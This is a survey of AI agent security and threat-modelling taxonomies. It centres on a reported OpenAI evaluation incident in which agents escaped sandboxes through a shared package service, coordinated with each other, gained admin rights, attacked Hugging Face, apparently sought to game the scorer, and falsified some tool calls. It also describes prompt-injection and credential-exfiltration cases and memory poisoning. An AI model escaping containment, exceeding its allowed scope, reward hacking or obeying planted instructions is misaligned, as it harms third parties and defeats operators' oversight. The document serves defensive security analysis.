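Lampson's storage channels played a large part in the OpenAI incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing whether an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, but all the agents shared a service for downloading software packages.

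METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

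OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. Agents in training runs had left each other notes through the same service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service and took it offline. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

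*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three security principles that failed. Complete mediation failed because the package service could make outside requests for the agents. Information flow failed because agents in separate sandboxes could all write to the service. Least privilege failed because permission to fetch packages let the agents gain much wider network access. Tamper resistance seems to have failed too, since isolation depended on a service that the agents took over.

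The cause is harder to determine. OpenAI mainly blames reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. Agents had also received rewards during training for probing their surroundings when the expected tools didn't work. This evidence suggests that the agents used forbidden means to pursue their assigned task.

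According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. The reasoning the agents wrote down suggests that many realised their tasks were impossible. They soon had a way to produce passing answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so METR thinks the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

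Some agents also risked their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. Pursuit of an assigned task doesn't explain this very well, although other agents often recruited those with little left to lose. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it partly from a general inclination to help their peers. For a newly arrived agent, a message from another agent worked much like a planted instruction, except that no outsider had written it. Three of the four causes may therefore have contributed to the same incident.

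METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The counts are therefore better supported than the motives. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that other incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from this one.

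### Whether the cause matters

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that a policy should block a prohibited action regardless of its cause. Its threat model neither assumes nor rules out that the model is misaligned, hacks its rewards or contains a hidden backdoor. Anthropic similarly argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that devises an unexpected plan.

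In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked for the employee's cloud credentials to be sent to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A rule that blocked the outgoing request would have worked no matter who entered the prompt, whereas a defence that looked for instructions from outsiders would have found none, because the prompt came from the employee.

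Such a rule only helps if someone has thought to forbid the action. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, discusses a gym's booking agent whose permissions specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. No sandbox would have stopped the agent from acting on someone else's reservation, since it was allowed to reach the booking system.

The opposing view is that the cause of a harmful action affects how likely the action is, how to detect it, and how to prevent another.

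OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. This average would offer little reassurance if an attacker were searching for the exceptions, as the earlier calculations on repeated attempts showed. It is much more reassuring without an attacker, although a persistent agent does some of the searching itself. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason about a task.

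Detection also differs because an investigator can find a planted instruction in the context, but there is none to find without an attacker. The agents in July wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, which made OpenAI's later reviews possible, but a model with a hidden objective might not. Logs are also less reliable than they look. METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report reconciles them.

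The right repair depends mainly on the cause. If a stranger's comment led to the harmful action, the developer can delete it. If impossible tasks or rewards for shortcuts led to it, the company can remove them. If the model has a misaligned objective, withdrawing it might be the only good option. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address it.

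The first view is right about enforcement, because a monitor has to decide before the action happens, and the cause of the July attack is still partly a matter of interpretation even after weeks of investigation. For everything the policy permits, the outcome depends on what the model tends to do, so the second view is right there.

### An untrusted model or a hostile one

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how the model behaves. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the model itself as the adversary. It assumes that the model is fully compromised or misaligned from the start and has complete knowledge of the available actions, the safety rules and how the system checks them. The model can poison the conversation, split a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps, and try to rewrite its own restrictions.

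In their design, software translates each proposed action into logical constraints, and a solver rejects any action that would lead to a forbidden state. If $S_{\text{reach}}$ is the set of states the agent can bring about and $S_{\text{mal}}$ is the set that breaks the rules, the goal is

$$S_{\text{reach}} \cap S_{\text{mal}} = \varnothing$$

whatever the model outputs. Wu and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests, which covered a multi-step money transfer and an attempt to extract company data. They also claim that training alone must leave some forbidden states reachable, because a model's behaviour is undecidable. This doesn't follow. Undecidability would mean that no general procedure can settle the question for every model, not that every model breaks the rules.

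A guarantee that holds for every possible model also holds for a malicious one, so the defenses in both papers have to stop the same proposals. The important difference between the threat models is that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* expects the model to attack the TCB. Wu and colleagues give their adversary superhuman planning ability but assume that it can't bypass the monitor or alter the solver, and they exclude side channels. The agents in July were surely less capable than that adversary, and they got out by attacking the supporting software.

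### Can system-level defences hold capable models?

Some security experts doubt that this kind of isolation will last. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the virtual machine exposes too much code to attack. Agents in separate sandboxes have also changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that a harmful instruction could spread like a computer worm among personal agents, which share email and workplace chat, even if no sandbox breaks.

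*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the July failures show that designers have to apply the principles across the whole boundary, including shared services, and not that containment is inherently ineffective. The paper also points out that engineers can check an explicit policy against a specification. Narrowing the policy never allows anything it previously excluded, provided the enforcement works, whereas further training of a model offers no such guarantee.

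Much of the July evidence supports this reply. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents write access to a shared service with a route to the internet. Anyone applying Lampson's 1973 transitivity rule would have spotted this problem without knowing of a particular flaw. Similarly, Anthropic's standard isolation software has been dependable, but a proxy it built itself failed. The proxy allowed traffic to the address of Anthropic's own service without checking the account, so a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there.

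Other evidence supports the objection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and they escaped through another flaw two days after OpenAI finished its first round of fixes. Two agents also independently took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and warns that agents may find the one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. If every large system contains such a mistake, repairs can never fully remove the "failure of implementation".

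The reply is also too easy to defend after the fact, because every escape reveals some flaw that somebody can always call an implementation error. In a fair test, the engineers would write down beforehand which components they trust and which channels they know about. It would favour the objection if capable agents then kept escaping through small, well-examined components or unlisted covert channels, or if each round of hardening delayed new models for less time than the last. If escapes became rare once a design met the principles, and the agents could still do useful work inside it, the reply would look much stronger.

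The July figures can't settle this. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, but they all shared one service with the same weaknesses, so they weren't thousands of independent tests of containment. OpenAI first cut off all outgoing network access for these workloads and later removed the package service from them. If agents now stay contained, that will mostly confirm that near-total isolation works. Giving equally capable agents a redesigned package service would be a more informative experiment, because installing packages is part of their work.

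## Threat taxonomies for agentic systems

A threat taxonomy is a classification of threats that engineers use to search a system for weaknesses and list beforehand what might go wrong. An analyst takes each part of the system and asks whether each kind of threat applies to it. The best-known taxonomy for ordinary software, STRIDE, dates from 1999. The newer taxonomies for agents don't all classify the same thing, so the stranger's comment on issue 745 has a different name in almost every one.

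### STRIDE and its diagram

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg proposed STRIDE in an internal memo at Microsoft. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: someone pretends to be another user or program.
- Tampering: someone changes data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: data reaches someone who shouldn't have it.
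- Denial of service: legitimate users can't use the system.
- Elevation of privilege: someone does a thing they have no permission to do.

Each of these breaches a property that the system should have. Spoofing breaches authentication, for example, and elevation of privilege breaches authorisation.

Analysts usually apply the six categories to a data-flow diagram, which shows people and outside systems, processes, data stores, and arrows for the data moving between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different privileges. In a common version of the method, the analyst considers all six kinds of threat for a process, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for an arrow. In a diagram of issue 745, the developer and GitLab would be outside the system, the harness and the model would be processes, and the key file and the saved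 notes would be data stores.

In a 2015 study by Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen, student teams using STRIDE listed few incorrect threats but overlooked many real ones. Even for ordinary software, then, a long list of threats is not evidence that the list is complete.

A common objection to using STRIDE for agents is that it assumes the analyst can state in advance what each process will do with its input. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) argues more mildly that methods such as STRIDE are based on traditional vulnerabilities and need to be extended or mapped to those of AI.

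The objection is about half right. The six categories assume very little, because they describe what goes wrong and not how. If the stranger obtains the API key through the agent, that is information disclosure, and if the stranger gets to use the developer's permissions, that can fairly be called "elevation of privilege". Both labels would still apply if the agent chose its actions at random.

STRIDE's diagram presumes that a process does what it was designed to do. On the arrow that carries the issue from GitLab, the analyst looks for someone who alters, reads or blocks the data on its way. Nobody does, since the comment arrives exactly as the stranger posted it, under the stranger's own account. The diagram has no symbol for data that a process may start to follow as instructions. The analyst also draws a process's outgoing arrows from its design, but an agent with a shell could have an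 arrow to almost anything on the machine. The analyst can draw all of them and treat the model as untrusted, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does. STRIDE then works, but the analyst finds a threat at every tool and gets little help in deciding which ones matter.

### Risks: the two OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its top-ten list of security risks in web applications. In February 2025 it published *Agentic AI*, which listed 15 threats. Version 1.1, published in December 2025, lists 17. OWASP starts from a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent, and leads the analyst through a series of questions. It doesn't follow a particular method of threat modelling.

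The first question is whether the agent works out for itself which steps to take. If it does, the analyst should consider manipulation of its goals, misaligned or deceptive behaviour, and actions that nobody can trace. The next is whether the agent relies on stored memory. This leads to memory poisoning and to "cascading hallucination", in which an agent produces a false statement, and its memory, its tools or other agents then reinforce it. The other threats on the list are:

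- in the agent's use of tools: tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, unexpected code execution and a compromised supply chain
- in its dealings with people: stolen or faked identities, reviewers overwhelmed with decisions, and users manipulated through an agent they trust
- in groups of agents: poisoned communication, rogue agents, people who exploit delegation between agents, and abuse of protocols such as MCP

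This is quite a good source of questions, and a developer could get through it in an afternoon. The definitions are less careful. In OWASP's summary table, misaligned behaviour arises "without direct malicious input", but in the longer description attackers can cause it through prompt injection, among other routes. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a planted comment that makes the agent lie counts as misaligned behaviour. OWASP also uses "agent hijacking" as an example of both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

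OWASP's examples of misalignment include an AI drone that reportedly treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, with lethal results. The US Air Force colonel who told this story in 2023 later said that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation.

Some of the advice would also fail to stop the attack on issue 745. OWASP recommends protecting against confused deputies by checking that whoever submits a prompt is authorised to perform the requested action. Here the developer submits the prompt and is authorised to read her own key file, so the check passes.

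The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is a shorter list for a wider audience. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched it, name the ten risks and attach a real incident to six of them. The security companies Auth0 and Palo Alto Networks, the latter in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, give short definitions. In plain words, the risks are:

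1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker changes the agent's main goal or gets it to follow hidden instructions.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts with excessive permissions or old credentials.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a third party's agent, tool or prompt template brings the danger with it.
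5. Unexpected code execution: crafted text leads the agent to write or run unsafe code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false or malicious content stays in the agent's memory and alters its later behaviour.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: faked or altered messages misdirect other agents.
8. Cascading failures: a false signal spreads through connected systems and does more damage at each step.
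9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a convincing explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended goals and acts against the people it works for.

According to OWASP (2025), over 100 people contributed to the Top 10, which took more than a year of research and review. An expert board with members from the US standards institute NIST, Microsoft and Amazon also reviewed it. OWASP still lists the December 2025 edition as current. Auth0 describes the list as ranked from most to least critical, but the launch post contains no figures on how severe or frequent the risks are.

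Expert review can catch omissions, but it doesn't show whether two analysts would put the same incident under the same heading. The launch post's examples suggest that they might not. It files an attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, under tool misuse, but the attacker got a destructive prompt into an official release of the assistant's extension, which looks like a textbook supply chain attack. It files the "GitHub MCP exploit" under supply chain vulnerabilities. As the security company Invariant Labs described that attack in May 2025, a stranger posted a malicious issue in a public repository, and an agent that read it leaked data from the user's private repositories. GitHub's MCP server was working as designed. This is the same kind of attack as issue 745, and it fits the definition of goal hijack at least as well as that of a supply chain vulnerability.

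The tenth risk, rogue agents, has a different weakness because sources describe it differently. Palo Alto Networks defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of misalignment and "self-directed action". Their example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, with no attacker involved. If one entry covers both agents that an outsider has taken over and agents that misbehave on their own, an analyst can't tell from it what to repair.

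### Layers and attacker techniques

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO in February 2025. Its author, Ken Huang, classifies threats by where they arise in the software:

1. Foundation models: the LLMs themselves.
2. Data operations: the stores of information that agents search and update.
3. Agent frameworks: the software for building agents, including the harness.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: servers, containers and networks.
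5. Evaluation and observability: testing and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance: access controls and rules, which cut across all the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the applications, users, marketplaces and other agents that an agent deals with.

An analyst using MAESTRO lists the threats in each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that practitioners consider it. OWASP didn't base its own list on MAESTRO, partly because a formal method can discourage newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers threats unrelated to agents.

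Huang derived the layers from a reference architecture for agents, not from a collection of attacks. They help a large company divide the work, because different teams usually run the servers and the monitoring. They fit prompt injection less well. The stranger's comment comes from the ecosystem, influences the foundation model, and leads the agent framework to run a command on the infrastructure, but no component in any layer is broken. Nearly everything of interest therefore falls in the last step of the method, which gives the analyst the least structure.

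MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a knowledge base called ATLAS, dating from 2021, that covers attacks on AI systems in general. It classifies them from the attacker's point of view, grouping techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. By late 2025 ATLAS had about 15 tactics and more than 60 techniques. In October 2025 MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques specific to agents, such as poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration, and sending out data through one of its tool calls.

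ATLAS is better supported by evidence than lists that experts compile from judgement, because it also collects case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. A case study shows that a technique has worked at least once, though not how often. It also puts the techniques in order, so a defender can ask what would have stopped the attack at each step. On issue 745, the stranger would plant an instruction, get the agent to read the key file, and have it post the contents and leave a note for later. But ATLAS doesn't cover an agent that posts the key by mistake, because its techniques require an attacker.

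### Failures and persistence

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. A failure mode is a way the system can go wrong, whether or not anyone intends it. The taxonomy sorts more than two dozen failure modes by whether they affect security or safety and whether they are new with agents or already known from other AI systems. For example, a compromised agent is a new security failure, while a misinterpreted instruction is a known safety failure that becomes more serious once the system can act on it.

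This taxonomy best fits the cases without an attacker. If the agent on issue 745 mistakes the real configuration file for a sample and posts it, "misinterpretation of instructions" is a reasonable label. Most of the other taxonomies would cover this mistake only if their categories were read broadly.

The red team based its classification on its own tests of Microsoft's systems and on interviews with outside practitioners. It also attacked an email assistant that had a memory, by planting an email that got the assistant to store an instruction to forward certain messages. The attack worked about 40% of the time, and over 80% of the time when the researchers told the assistant to check its memory before answering. The experiment is good evidence about memory poisoning, but it doesn't test the classification.

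The taxonomies are also not fully independent of one another. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's document refers to OWASP's threat list, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team sat on the review board for OWASP's Top 10. Both list memory poisoning, but that agreement partly reflects the views of the same people.

Another proposal from April 2025 gives time a category of its own. The Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, or ATFAA, by Vineeth Sai Narajala and Om Narayan, has nine threats in five domains:

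- the agent's reasoning, which an attacker might divert or whose objective might drift
- persistence over time, through poisoned memory and "belief loops"
- the execution of actions, through unauthorised operations and wasted computing resources
- trust boundaries, through faked identities and users who trust the agent too much
- governance, through reviewers with too many alerts and behaviour that hides from audits

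In a belief loop, an agent saves a false statement, reads it in a later session and treats it as confirmation, without any further attack. A domain for persistence prompts the analyst to ask what survives the end of a session. The developer with issue 745 would find both the saved note and the transcript by asking this. An analyst using STRIDE would find them only by treating the notes as a data store that a stranger can write to.

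Persistence doesn't work very well as a separate domain, because any kind of attack can persist, much as any attack has a point of entry. A planted note might cause an unauthorised action or leak a secret a month later, so it belongs in two or three domains at once. Narajala and Narayan's framework is also conceptual, with no experiment to test whether the five domains help anyone find threats.

### Several labels for one threat

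If one attack fits several categories, a taxonomy can give it several labels on purpose. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, represent a threat as

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the affected surface, such as the agent's memory or its tools. $\mathcal{B}$ is the trust boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, such as the one between the agent and a tool. $\mathcal{P}$ is the violated security property, such as confidentiality, availability, or a newer property like goal integrity, which means that the agent still pursues its authorised objective. These three describe the threat. The fourth, $\mathcal{A}$, records the evidence by listing the kinds of system, single-agent or multi-agent, on which researchers have tried the attack.

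Two studies show why a taxonomy needs more than one label for attacks between agents. In AiTM, an attacker alters messages between agents to redirect their behaviour. MAMA measures a confidentiality failure, the leaking of personal data from one agent to another. The difference matters when choosing how to connect agents. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable to AiTM's altered messages, but chains were among the arrangements that generally leaked least in MAMA.

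Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies published from 2022 to 2026 and grouped the threats into 32 families. The number depends heavily on how they defined the families. They put "indirect prompt injection" in a family about hijacked instructions and "environmental instruction injection" in one about manipulated surroundings, though both consist of instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. The three papers they cite for the second are among the seven they cite for the first. The researchers acknowledge that the families overlap. In describing their method, they don't report how often independent coders agreed on the labels.

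They also criticize older taxonomies for hiding the path an attack takes through a system, but their own scheme only partly fixes this because its labels have no order. For issue 745, the labels would include the agent's reasoning, memory and tools, but would not show that the comment came first, the note second and the next leak a week later. An analyst who needs the sequence has to record it separately, perhaps with the help of an ATLAS case study.

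The fourth label, the most unusual part of the scheme, separates threats that people have described from threats they have tested. To look at testing more closely, Baek and colleagues selected 22 experimental studies with public code, prompts or data. Sixteen used a single agent and six used several. Most of the evidence concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools, with much less on human oversight or on compromises that persist across sessions. Studies without public materials might fill some of these gaps, so the figures describe only the selected studies.

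### One decisive mechanism for each attack

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) assign each attack to exactly one class based on its decisive mechanism, the step that makes the attack work. They screened 186 sources, kept 98, and extracted 284 distinct attacks.

| Class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 | 21 |
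| Poisoned memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 | 14 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Skills and the supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Manipulated goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 4 |

Written rules settle the borderline cases. Malicious text in a tool's description counts as a tool attack, because the attacker manipulates the tool's interface. An attack that poisons memory counts as a memory attack only if it couldn't work without the stored state. An attack in a system with several agents counts as a multi-agent attack only if it depends on communication between them.

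Other rules define what counts as one attack. Changing the wording, the victim model or the attacker's goal doesn't make a new one. The same malicious instruction in a web page and in an email is one attack if it exploits the same confusion of instructions and data. But a skill file that persuades the model and one that runs hidden code are two attacks, even if they arrive in the same package. The comment on issue 745 would probably become two records. The key leak is prompt injection, which takes effect as soon as the agent reads the comment. The saved note is a memory attack because it works only when a later session loads it.

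An exclusive classification allows a test of whether people can apply it. Two coders classified the attacks independently, and Truong-Le and colleagues report that they chose the same class in 78.62% of the comparable cases. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.75, which implies a chance agreement of roughly 15%. By the usual standards this is a good result for a judgement of this kind, and none of the other taxonomies for agents has a comparable figure behind it.

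However, the "comparable cases" exclude most of the records. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 different records appeared in both sets. The coders' choice of class could be compared for 159 of these, and they agreed on about 125. They usually agreed on the class of an attack they had both identified, but they often didn't identify the same attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A further review against the sources settled the disagreements and produced the final 284.

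Recognising the attack is the harder part of modelling threats to a real system, because an analyst starts with only a diagram, whereas the coders had written descriptions of attacks. The STRIDE results, with few wrong threats but many missing ones, also suggest this.

The counts don't measure danger either, because a single paper that lists a dozen variations can move a class up the table. Tool attacks are the largest class, but they come from 21 sources, while the 57 prompt injection attacks come from 38.

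Besides classifying each attack, the researchers recorded where it enters and what sets it off. In 28 attacks, malicious outside content took effect as soon as the agent processed it. In 33, the attacker altered a tool's description, and the change took effect when the agent selected or used the tool. Of the 34 memory attacks, 31 took effect when the agent retrieved what it had stored, so an evaluation that ends after one session would miss most of them. Some of the other patterns follow from the definitions, such as the fact that all 19 backdoors wait for a trigger.

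### Where the model's unpredictability goes

It is fairer to judge these taxonomies by whether an analyst who has used one knows what to check, and where, when a model might act on anything it reads, than by whether they would stop the stranger, since a taxonomy can't enforce anything. The classical threat model doesn't give analysts this guidance.

| Taxonomy | Publisher and date | What it classifies | Categories | Mutually exclusive? | Unpredictable model behaviour |
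|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Microsoft, 1999 | Violations | 6 | No | Not represented |
| *Agentic AI* | OWASP, February 2025, updated December 2025 | Threats | 17 | No | A category |
| Top 10 | OWASP, December 2025 | Risks | 10 | No | A category |
| MAESTRO | Cloud Security Alliance, February 2025 | Layers of the system | 7 | The layers are, but threats can cross them | A cause |
| ATLAS | MITRE, since 2021 | Attacker techniques | Over 60 | No | Not represented |
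| Failure modes | Microsoft, April 2025 | Failures | Over two dozen | No | Several categories |
| ATFAA | Narajala and Narayan, April 2025 | Threats by domain | 9 in 5 domains | No | Part of a category (drift) |
| *Connecting the Dots* | Baek and colleagues, 2026 | Combinations of labels | 32 families | No | A category, if an attacker can cause or exploit it |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Truong-Le and colleagues, 2026 | Attacks by mechanism | 8 | Yes | Excluded |

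Three entries in the last column need explanation. Huang cites agents' unpredictability as one reason older methods fall short, so in MAESTRO it is a cause of threats in general. Baek and colleagues include misalignment that somebody has induced or implanted, or that amounts to a security failure, but not general alignment failures. Truong-Le and colleagues excluded ordinary model errors and hallucinations when selecting sources, which is reasonable in a study of malicious attacks.

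No taxonomy in the table expresses a model's unpredictability as a likelihood. "Agent goal hijack" covers both a model that follows one planted instruction in 500 and a model that follows one in five, although the two should have very different permissions. Some scoring schemes try to add this likelihood.

Making unpredictability its own category is the most common choice and probably the least helpful. It lists "misaligned behaviour" beside "resource overload" as a separate threat, although misbehaviour is one of the ways that tool misuse, leaked secrets and poisoned notes come about. MAESTRO's treatment is more accurate because it allows a cause to apply to every layer. However, it lacks a step that turns the cause into a requirement, for instance that every tool must be safe to expose to a model that might request anything.

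OWASP does attach countermeasures to each of its 17 threats, and these vary in kind. For unexpected code execution it recommends a sandbox and restricted permissions, which hold whatever the model decides. For manipulated goals it suggests, among other things, that a second model check the first for deviations. An attacker can try to fool that model too. A team that ticks off both entries will have closed part of the gap in one case and perhaps only narrowed it in the other, and nothing in the list marks the difference. (Li and colleagues' inventory of missing operating-system mechanisms is a useful companion here, because it lists absent defences where a taxonomy lists threats.)

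The scheme of Baek and colleagues comes closest, in principle, to specifying what a reference monitor should enforce. A reference monitor needs a boundary at which to check actions and a property to protect, and two of the scheme's labels roughly supply these. For the leaked key, the boundary is between the agent and GitLab and the property is confidentiality, which suggests a check on what the agent may post. A label such as "goal hijack" does not suggest such a specific check. The analyst still has to do the hard parts, which are writing the rule and finding software that has enough information to apply it.

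*Agents of Chaos* measures how far defenses lag behind the naming of threats. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. In 382 of them, nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack. Of the 278 tested cases, they rated the protection as strong in only 32, meaning that the safeguard addressed the attack's core mechanism and left the attacker little chance of success. They rated it as partial in 107 and limited in 139.

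The literature also has little on what to do after an attack. Of the 452 safeguards in the study, 247 are meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Fourteen repair the damage, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and two support recovery through measures such as revoking a compromised component. A developer who finds the stranger's note in her agent's memory can find a name for the attack in most of these taxonomies, but few tested instructions for removing the note.

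## One agent analysed with four threat-modelling methods

The coding agent on issue 745 is small enough to analyse in full with more than one method. The comparison below applies STRIDE, OWASP's Top 10 for agents, MAESTRO, and Li and colleagues' checklist of operating-system mechanisms. It is an original analysis by one analyst who already knew the five cases, so it can show what each method leads an analyst to look for, but not how many threats a team would find in practice.

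### The agent and the five cases

The agent is the same as before, with one addition: a calendar tool, from a third party's MCP server, that reports the date.

| Element | Role in the diagram | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Outside party | Herself |
| GitLab | Outside party | Maintainers and any stranger |
| Calendar tool | Outside party | Its supplier |
| Harness | Process | Its makers, and the agent if it can edit the settings |
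| Model | Process | Everyone whose text enters the context |
| Shell | Process | The model |
| API key file | Data store | The developer |
| Project folder | Data store | The developer and the agent |
| Saved notes | Data store | The agent, and so indirectly any stranger |

The developer's request, the issue's comments, the calendar tool's output and the saved notes all flow through the harness into the model's context. The model's tool calls flow back to the harness, which posts to GitLab, queries the calendar tool or starts the shell. A shell command can read and write all three data stores and reach the network.

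There are four trust boundaries:

- Between outsiders' text and the harness. This one runs through the middle of a GitLab page. Meng and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who controls an issue's title and description but not the website.
- Between the calendar tool and the harness.
- Between the model and the harness, if the analyst treats the model as untrusted.
- Between one session and the next, which the saved notes cross.

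The five cases are:

1. Planted instruction: the stranger's comment tells the agent to do something the developer didn't ask for.
2. Key disclosure: the API key ends up in a public reply.
3. False note: the agent saves the stranger's false claim that version 2.1 fixes the bug, and a later session relies on it.
4. False time: the calendar tool reports a date a week ahead, so the agent publishes details of a security bug too early.
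5. Destructive mistake: the developer asks the agent to clear out old test files, and it deletes a folder of her unsaved work. Nobody attacked it.

The first two have close counterparts in practice. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report filed with Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. The report contained a comment that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. The comment instructed the project's agent for finding duplicate issues to encode its GitHub access token and store it where a later step might print it.

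### Where each method puts the cases

In the next table, "yes" means that one of the method's standard questions leads fairly directly to the case. "Redrawn" means that it does so only if the analyst draws the model as an untrusted process.

| Case | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MAESTRO | Operating-system checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Elevation of privilege (redrawn) | Goal hijack (yes) | Enters at layer 7, acts through layers 1 and 3 (partly) | Privilege levels (partly) |
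| Key disclosure | Information disclosure (yes) | Goal hijack, tool misuse or privilege abuse (partly) | Layer 2 or 4 (yes) | Files and privileges (yes) |
| False note | Tampering (redrawn) | Memory poisoning (yes) | Layer 2 (yes) | Persistent state (yes) |
| False time | Spoofing or tampering (partly) | Supply chain or cascading failures (no) | Layer 3 or 7 (no) | Time (yes) |
| Destructive mistake | Tampering or denial of service (redrawn) | Tool misuse or rogue agents (yes) | Layer 1 or 3, with the damage in layer 4 (partly) | Reliability (yes) |

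The table below gives the control that each placement suggests. Where a method prescribes no control, the table gives the one that the label most naturally suggests.

| Case | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MAESTRO | Operating-system checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Check each tool call against the task | Watch for changes of goal | Validate data between layers | Give outside text fewer privileges |
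| Key disclosure | Deny access to the file | Use narrow, short-lived credentials | Manage secrets centrally | Exclude the file from the sandbox |
| False note | Protect the notes from changes | Check notes before saving them | Validate stored data | Record each note's origin |
| False time | Authenticate the tool | Vet the supplier | Vet the supplier | Have the harness read the machine's clock |
| Destructive mistake | Limit write access | Confirm destructive commands | Check permissions when calling tools | Make changes reversible |

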